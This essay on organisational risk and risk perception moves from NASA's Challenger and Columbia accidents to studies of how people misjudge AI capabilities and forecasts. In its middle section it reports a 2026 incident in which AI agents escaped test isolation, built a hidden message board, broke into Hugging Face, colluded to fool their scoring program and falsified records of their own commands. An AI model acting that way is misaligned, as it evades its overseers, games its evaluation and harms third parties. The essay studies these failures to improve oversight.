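The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what followed the normalisation of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to treat a repeated warning sign as acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, she describes a cycle that NASA went through many times:

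1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, which made the risk look smaller at the next review.

At each review, NASA compared the latest O-ring damage with what it had accepted at the previous review. The original design allowed for no erosion, but once NASA had accepted a little, slightly more seemed like a small step. A supervisor who compares each week's error rate only with the previous week's makes the same mistake. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA eventually waived its requirements for the O-rings instead of redesigning the joint, because the second ring had always held the gas in.

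According to Vaughan, in *System Effects*, the shuttle engineers saw signs of danger in the O-rings, but the signs were hard to read. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every mission also produced anomalies in many other parts, which drew attention away from the O-rings.

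The safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that seven of the 24 earlier flights had O-ring damage. If each of those seven had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, there was still a 48 per cent chance that all seven would return safely. If the risk was only 1 per cent per flight, that chance was 93 per cent. Seven safe returns were therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, which shouldn't reassure anyone who had good reason to suspect the higher risk.

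The night before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, engineers warned that the cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. They didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains. The discussion concentrated on the flights with damage, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. But the commission found a clear pattern when it included the undamaged flights:

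| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The commission chose the dividing line between cold and warm flights after the accident, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it was. Still, someone who reasoned perfectly from NASA's records would have had good reason to postpone the launch.

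### Why nobody higher up stopped it

Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, contrary to the usual suspicion that managers hid bad news from their superiors. But senior officials depended on the engineers closest to the problem for both the data and its interpretation. When those engineers judged the joint safe to fly, NASA's four levels of review passed their judgement upwards without overturning it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problem was.

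NASA's internal safety staff couldn't correct the error, because they depended on the rest of the agency for funding and couldn't run tests of their own. The agency also needed to keep to its launch schedule to secure money from Congress. It always stopped flying to repair an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it wouldn't stop to thoroughly study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

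Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been breaking off for years, and engineers had come to see it as harmless. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the investigating board, found the same causes as in the *Challenger* accident. After that accident, NASA had moved managers, rewritten its procedures and hired more safety staff. But it never gave its new safety office the authority the commission had recommended, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

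Vaughan's evidence comes from an accident, so it can't show how often the process ends badly. NASA must have accepted many other anomalies in the same way without anyone getting hurt, and it could never have flown the shuttle if it had grounded it for every anomaly. Experiments can at least test one part of the process at a time.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A safe return with a damaged O-ring is a near miss, an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one of their experiments, all participants saw the same data about past failures before making a risky decision, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices.

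Taking reassurance from a near miss isn't always a mistake. Someone who has no idea how dangerous an activity is should lower their estimate somewhat each time it ends well. But if good data already show how often failures happen, a lucky escape should change the estimate very little. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the calculated risk from the risk that people feel. On their account, a near miss can make people feel safer even if their estimate of the danger stays the same. A project's paperwork could then contain an accurate estimate while its managers behaved as if the danger were smaller.

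Not all near misses have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined situations such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that *didn't* happen took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that *almost* happened were more careful. The O-rings allowed both interpretations, because an engineer could truthfully report either that the backup seal had worked or that the main seal had failed.

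These experiments isolate one step of Vaughan's cycle, but their participants faced imaginary dangers and decided alone. Managers at NASA had years of data, colleagues who could object and real lives at stake, so the experiments can't show how strong the effect was there.

### An experiment that one of its authors disowned

Vaughan's account also implies that people accept a large departure from a standard more readily if it develops slowly. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. Participants had to accept or reject an estimate of its contents, and before accepting one they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent.

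Half of the participants saw the estimates stay near $10 for ten rounds and then jump to $14. The other half saw them rise by 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates from the eleventh round to the sixteenth.

Participants earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved. In one round in ten, chosen at random, a computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was more than 10 per cent out. These rules determine how much a person would earn on average by approving each estimate, ignoring small random variations in the amounts:

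| Round | Estimate, sudden change | Estimate, gradual change | Average earnings from approving the gradual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 40 cents |
| 4 | $10.00 | $11.20 | −5 cents |
| 7 | $10.00 | $12.40 | about 0 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $13.60 | 4 cents |
| 11 to 16 | $14.00 | $14.00 | 6 cents |

Gino and Bazerman reported that people accepted inflated estimates more often when the estimates had risen gradually, and found the same pattern in three further studies. They attributed at least part of the effect to people not noticing the change. The first study alone couldn't establish that, because even someone who knew the jar held $10 could expect to earn 6 cents by approving a $14 estimate. People who had already signed for $13.60 may also have been reluctant to admit they had been wrong.

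Bazerman later helped repeat one of the paper's studies, and the new study did not confirm the original result. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The paper should therefore carry almost no weight as evidence that people overlook slow misconduct.

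Evidence is mixed on whether people slide into misconduct themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students could earn money for maths problems. The results suggested that small temptations lead to larger misdeeds. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, severe corruption was more likely when people had the opportunity for it straight away than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. Both studies also looked at people's own wrongdoing, which is different from noticing someone else's.

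There is therefore much less experimental support for gradual acceptance than the fame of Vaughan's theory suggests. Her account could still be right, because O-ring damage came and went, whereas the estimates rose steadily. The breaks in the damage gave engineers reasons to believe they had fixed it.

### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

An incident in the summer of 2026 is a more recent test of these ideas. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents that were each supposed to work alone, without free access to the internet. The tests included ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the agents' full abilities, and relied on isolation to prevent harm.

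The agents could, however, install programs from a shared software store inside the company. In May, some began to leave notes for each other there, and the store became an unofficial message board. In July, agents that were communicating in this way broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence:

| Date | What happened | What people did |
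|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents made the software store crash | Responders investigated after an alert the next day |
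| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store | They took it offline, withdrew the agents' access and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its security tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged other unusual activity | Responders investigated and began to shut down ExploitGym |
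| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI says that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. By then, the responders of 27 June had known about the board for more than a week.

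Neither company could identify the culprit from its own records alone. As with the two altimeters on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, somebody had to compare two sources. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Even the alert of 19 July came from separate activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face.

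### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

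Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and they weren't trying to harm the company. They believed the program would check *how* they had reached their answers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

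This evidence about the agents is fairly good. The researchers had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which they estimate cover just over 90 per cent of activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

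The investigation provides almost no independent evidence about the human decisions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at records from 7 July onwards. The signals in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope. The researchers spent six days at the company, which could remove any non-public information from their report. They say they noted any important removals.

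They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers have only OpenAI's account of what staff knew and why they carried on, and the company has an obvious interest in how that account sounds.

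### Why did the tests continue?

Automation complacency, in which supervisors check too little, doesn't explain the decision of 27 June. A tool had raised an alarm, and people investigated and correctly identified the source, which signal detection theory would count as a hit. They failed afterwards, when deciding what the discovery meant and who else should hear about it. Complacency could explain what happened after the tests resumed. OpenAI says it detected nothing suspicious from 8 July until 19 July, while the agents rebuilt their message board and carried out the attack. Nobody outside the company can tell whether staff checked too little in those days or had no signal to see.

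The best-supported explanation is that information didn't reach the people who needed it. An internal team had seen the communication in May and responders had traced it in June, yet the leaders in charge of the response in July didn't know about it. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy is close to this, but NASA's senior officials knew about the O-rings and accepted the engineers' view that they were safe. OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know about the message board at all. A better explanation of the risk might have helped NASA, but OpenAI's leaders first needed to be told the basic facts.

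OpenAI's staff also seem to have misclassified the problem. On 5 and 6 July they treated it as a security fault, blocking the weakness that had given the agents control of the store and reporting it to the developer. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't address the agents' tendency to work together. Wijk and colleagues found that the first agents in their data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and that by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages again by a different route. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and has revised how it handles them.

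The repairs failed partly because staff had put the problem in the wrong category and partly because the security was still too weak. If the rebuilt store had kept the agents completely apart, their readiness to cooperate wouldn't have mattered. But a team that had understood the agents' cooperation would have had more reason to look for other routes between them before restarting the tests.

Habituation, which is central to Vaughan's theory, is plausible but harder to show. OpenAI says that agents commonly find unintended ways to score well and that it constantly works to reduce this. In a test where agents are supposed to practise hacking, an alert about suspicious network activity may also look like a sign that the test is working. Such an alert would then be routine in Vaughan's sense. But NASA formally accepted O-ring damage repeatedly over several years, while OpenAI's account covers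 only a few weeks and one clear decision to carry on, and its staff took the store offline on 5 July. The decision of 27 June looks like one round of the cycle Vaughan describes, which isn't enough to establish that people had gradually lowered their standards.

A company that stops a test also loses time and money. Much of the damage from a break-in falls on others, in this case Hugging Face. Like the supervisors who have to be paid to check, the people deciding whether to stop may not have enough reason to be careful. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that cost or deadlines influenced its staff, and the outside researchers didn't investigate the question.

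### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI says that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". That caveat is partly fair. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages come from the days after the tests resumed, so nobody could have used them on 27 June or 7 July. OpenAI also doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the important one would have been much harder to pick out at the time than it is in a table of nine dates.

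The tests were acceptable with safeguards switched off only because the agents were isolated. By 27 June responders knew that the agents were communicating, and another team had seen them use the internet without permission a month earlier. Anyone who knew both facts would have known that the main protection had already failed, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. That was a good reason to stop the test until somebody had repaired the isolation.

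The on-call staff may not have known what the other team had seen in May, and OpenAI doesn't say what reasons they gave, so they weren't necessarily careless. Perhaps no single person had enough information to stop, although the organisation as a whole did.

The decision of 7 July is harder to defend as a decision by the company. By then, staff had also seen evidence that agents had taken control of the store. They restarted the tests one day after a rebuilt store came online, and agents reached the internet again within hours. Over the following days, OpenAI started experiments that Wijk and colleagues say involved tens of thousands of agents. A trial with a handful of agents might have revealed the problem at much lower risk.

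### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. These are systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that one failure leads to another before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help much, because each one adds new interactions.

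OpenAI's software store fits this argument well. It was partly a safety measure, meant to give agents the programs they needed while reducing their contact with the internet, but it became the agents' meeting place. The attack also moved too fast for most organisations to respond. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

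Around the same time as Perrow, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than his theory would suggest. Staff in these organisations treated small failures as signs of larger problems, and let people with relevant expertise make urgent decisions whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor who saw a danger could halt operations without asking a superior.

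Critics replied that the researchers had chosen organisations whose good records might partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons programme, which seemed to support the high-reliability view because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a series of dangerous near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

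The two views conflict less than they seem to. A system with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year has a 64 per cent chance of at least one in 50 years. If better management cuts the yearly chance to 0.2 per cent, the 50-year figure falls to about 10 per cent. Perrow could still say that an accident will happen eventually, and the Berkeley researchers could say that good management prevents most accidents. They disagree about how far an organisation can reduce the risk and how long it can keep the risk low. NASA's experience after *Challenger* supports Perrow's pessimism about keeping the risk low, although Vaughan thinks that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented.

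Perrow's theory helps to explain why agents in the OpenAI incident found an unexpected way to communicate, and why nobody stopped the attack once it had begun. It doesn't explain the ten days between 27 June and 7 July, when people knew about the message board and had time to act. In a similar situation on an aircraft carrier, a sailor would have halted flight operations.

Copying the carriers would still be difficult. A sailor who sees an obstacle on the deck may be able to clear it in a few minutes. An engineer who sees agents exchanging notes may need days to work out whether this is dangerous, while a large research programme waits. If most such alerts are harmless, a company that always stops will face constant pressure to relax the rule, and each harmless alert will seem to justify relaxing it a little more.

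## Do people underestimate the risks of AI, or overestimate them?

Accident reports describe many people who underestimated a danger, because that mistake causes accidents. Overestimating a danger can also do harm, but nobody opens an inquiry when a hospital turns down a program that would have served its patients well. To find out whether people generally underestimate the risks of AI, we need evidence that could also have shown that they overestimate them.

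The question also combines three judgements: what a system can do, how often it fails, and how bad the consequences could be. People can overestimate one and underestimate another. Someone might be sure that an AI agent could never break into another company's computers, and also believe that it gets most spreadsheets wrong when it gets nearly all of them right. These errors can cancel out. If a system fails once in 100 tasks and each failure costs $10, the average loss is 10 cents a task. A user who believes it fails once in 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $100 is wrong about both numbers by a factor of ten, but would still calculate the correct average loss.

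### Failures that most users never see

Suppose an AI assistant has a 1 in 200 chance each week of a serious failure, such as deleting the wrong files. The chance that a user gets through a year without one is 0.995⁵², or 77 per cent. Among 1,000 users, the year would go roughly like this:

| Failures in the year | Users | Failure rate that their own record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 771 | Zero |
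| One | 201 | 1 week in 52 |
| Two or more | 28 | 1 week in 26, or worse |

The users' combined records give the correct failure rate, about 260 failures in 52,000 weeks, but no single user's record does. Three quarters of users see no failures, and the rest see a failure rate at least 3.8 times the true one. Most people will therefore underestimate the risk even if they pay perfect attention and believe exactly what they see.

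Psychologists have found this pattern in gambling experiments. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others had two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money.

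One of the problems resembles a rare failure. The students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. In the second group, 12 students had seen the big loss less often than expected from its true odds. All 12 gambled, compared with only 6 of the other 13.

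Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and across all the problems, 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds would predict. They also seemed to give more weight to recent outcomes, which seldom include a rare one. The second half of a student's samples predicted the final choice 75 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

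Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that ignoring rare losses may not be a bias, since some people never see one. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for unlucky samples. Even if sampling were the whole explanation, users of our AI assistant could still underestimate its risks, because they can't test it hundreds of times to see its rare failures.

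The experiment is a limited guide to AI because its "rare" events had a 2.5 to 20 per cent chance of happening and the worst loss was 64 cents. It also shows that people who read the odds tend to make the opposite error and give rare events too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues suggest this could be why parents who read about a vaccine's side effects worry more than doctors, who have given it to many patients and seldom seen any. By the same reasoning, someone who reads a news story about an AI agent that wiped a database may overrate the danger, while someone who has used the same agent happily for a year may underrate it.

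### Giving up on a machine after seeing it err

The 229 users who did see a failure may go too far the other way. The best-known evidence for this comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In five experiments, participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do in their course. The model was more accurate, but participants who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't.

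A small sample can't fully explain this result, because it held even among people who had seen the model beat the human. They seem to have forgiven a person's errors more readily than a machine's. Perhaps they expected the machine to be perfect, or thought the person would learn from mistakes and the machine wouldn't. The second belief was reasonable for a fixed formula, but it didn't justify choosing a forecaster who was doing worse.

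Later work narrowed the finding. In 2018, the same three researchers showed that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A year later, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker among people with forecasting expertise, and when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail, so the two sets of results are compatible. People may start out trusting a machine too much and then lose too much of that trust when it errs. But in Riley's experiments, a third of the pilots kept using automation throughout the period when it was failing.

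### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

Even a user with a long record of an AI system's performance has to guess how well it will do on a new kind of task. People usually guess the way they would about another person. If a colleague can solve a difficult integral, we assume she can also add up a restaurant bill.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan tested how well people predict which questions language models will answer correctly. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people change their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another, and compared those expectations with the models' actual answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

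That sounds paradoxical, but invented figures show how it can happen. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs 10, and a user has 100 questions:

| | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model with obvious gaps | 50 | 48 | 2 | 28 |
| Strong model with hidden gaps | 95 | 85 | 10 | −15 |

The strong model answers far more questions correctly. But because it answers hard questions well, the user trusts it on nearly everything, including the ten questions it gets wrong.

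The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a similar habit when they asked people to predict how well an AI system would do on maths questions. People expected it to struggle where humans struggle, and they treated a failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability overall. But the system's performance was unrelated to how hard humans found the questions.

This habit produces errors in both directions. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may conclude that it can't find a flaw in a bank's software, and so underestimate what it can do. Another user who sees it solve an olympiad problem may underestimate how often it fails and stop checking its arithmetic. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones get far more of the easy questions right, so the hidden gaps may now be rarer and therefore harder to find.

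### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI system is helping them while they are using it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers did 246 real tasks, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. Put in terms of a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were:

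| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| What developers predicted beforehand | 76 minutes |
| What developers believed afterwards | 80 minutes |
| What the trial measured | 119 minutes |

The slowdown is a less certain finding than the developers' misjudgement, although it drew most of the attention. The slowdown's margin of error runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true figure might have been only 102 minutes. Even then, the developers would have been wrong by more than 20 minutes. This is why METR (2025), in an article on how it communicates its results, described the finding that people are bad at estimating the speed-up as much more robust.

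METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers now seemed to finish tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and 47 new ones 4 per cent faster. Both margins of error include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the real benefit is likely to be larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

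If the 18 per cent is roughly right, the original developers' belief that AI made them about 20 per cent faster was badly wrong in early 2025 and nearly correct by the end of the year. The tools seem to have improved, but the developers had not necessarily become better judges, because their expectations may have risen too. Neither trial measures danger, but they do show that people can badly misjudge how well an AI system is working, even after weeks of daily use. Supervisors have to rely heavily on such impressions.

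### Why fast growth catches people out

AI systems also change quickly, so a correct impression goes out of date. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern continued. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half of that.

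If a series grows as *e*^(*bx*), where *x* is the number of years and *b* sets the rate of growth, people extend it as if *b* were only a small fraction of its true value, typically less than a fifth. In the pollution example, *b* is 1. Someone who uses a fifth of that expects growth of 22 per cent a year instead of 172 per cent, and predicts about 400 instead of 22,000. A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restates this finding and reports the result given in its title. More recently, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that its 521 participants extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential curves.

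*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did considerably better when the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of them answered correctly in that case.

Some of the low answers may not be mistakes, though. Very few things keep multiplying by 2.7 every year for a decade, so a person who expects pollution to level off is using sensible background knowledge. The experimenters counted that person as wrong because they had decided that the growth would continue. Anyone who forecasts AI progress also has to judge whether growth will continue, but nobody has set the answer in advance.

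### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has the best records for checking this. In 2022 it held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and experts in fields such as AI. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four AI questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters only 9.7 per cent. Experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent.

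These four misses are less serious than they look, because they are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But better language models caused all four, so they were likely to happen together or not at all, and in that case the chance could have been as high as 2.3 per cent. The forecasters also weren't simply pessimistic about technology, since they expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

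The institute's newer panel has made the same kind of error, however. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The test contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher score of 53 per cent for the end of 2025. Both sources therefore show that the median forecast was too low.

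The most recent comparison concerns the longest software tasks that an AI system completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

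The same experts gave an even chance that the record would reach eight hours by 2030. So they expected it to multiply by about 2.3 in eight months, then take three or four years to multiply by that much again. Even a straight line through their first two figures would reach eight hours in the second half of 2028, so difficulty with exponential curves can't fully explain their later date. They must have expected progress to slow down. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 is what a straight line gives.

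Todd, who sits on this panel and argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, admits to some of the same errors. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on the maths test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September. One reason, he writes, is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he reasonably put his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also admits a plainer mistake, which was failing to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

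Other forecasts have missed in both directions, some too low or too late and some too high or too early:

| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic reaches $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | Too low: $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem as hard as the famous Millennium problems by about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Probably far too late: OpenAI claims to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians haven't confirmed it |
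| AI solves 85% of the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | Too high: 74.5% |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Too early |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Too early |
| Radiologists are obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Too early |

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI surpasses people in almost everything within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and put real progress at about 65 per cent of the pace it described. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. Their predictions were therefore too early, but the error was smaller than that of most panels, whose predictions were too late.

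The last three rows come from the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades only one of five settled predictions as having come true. It deliberately collects the loudest claims, which tend to be bold. The Forecasting Research Institute asks everyone the same questions, so its results are a much better guide to what informed people in general believed. On that evidence, most of them have recently underestimated what AI systems can do in tests. They did better on the wider effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by now.

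### What surprised an investigator

Tests measure what AI systems do when asked. People can also underestimate what the systems will do unasked, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had spent years thinking about such dangers, was one of the outside researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Afterwards she listed five things she had got wrong at the start.

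She had wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that they wanted the answers to their tasks, and that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, to press others to do the same, or to tamper with the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the records, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

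All five surprises suggested more danger than Cotra had expected, even though she was unusually well prepared. But she formed her first impression before OpenAI had published the main facts, and a perfect observer with the same limited information might have guessed much the same. Investigators also tend to be called in when something extraordinary has happened, and an incident that turns out to be less remarkable than it sounded rarely leads to a published list of surprises.

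Her conclusions go further than the evidence. She writes that, compared with the cheating by AI systems known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but no scale exists for measuring this. One could also describe the agents as trying far too hard to pass a test, with no interest in power. People will be able to check her prediction that, within about six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

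### What the public and the researchers fear

Of the three judgements, how bad the consequences could be is the hardest to study, because the worst ones haven't happened and researchers can only ask people what they expect. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a Swedish newspaper's questions to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026.

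| People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | Median 10%, average 18% |
| Nordic researchers and experts | What is the chance of this by 2050? | Some gave 60–80%, some thought it low, some said nobody can estimate it |
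| AI researchers (Cybernews) | Could AI that improves itself be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 64% found it very or somewhat plausible |

In the first two rows, 53 per cent is a share of people and 10 per cent is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that the public is five times as worried as the experts. We don't know what chance people have in mind when they call something "somewhat likely". Some may mean 60 per cent, and others may only mean that they wouldn't rule it out.

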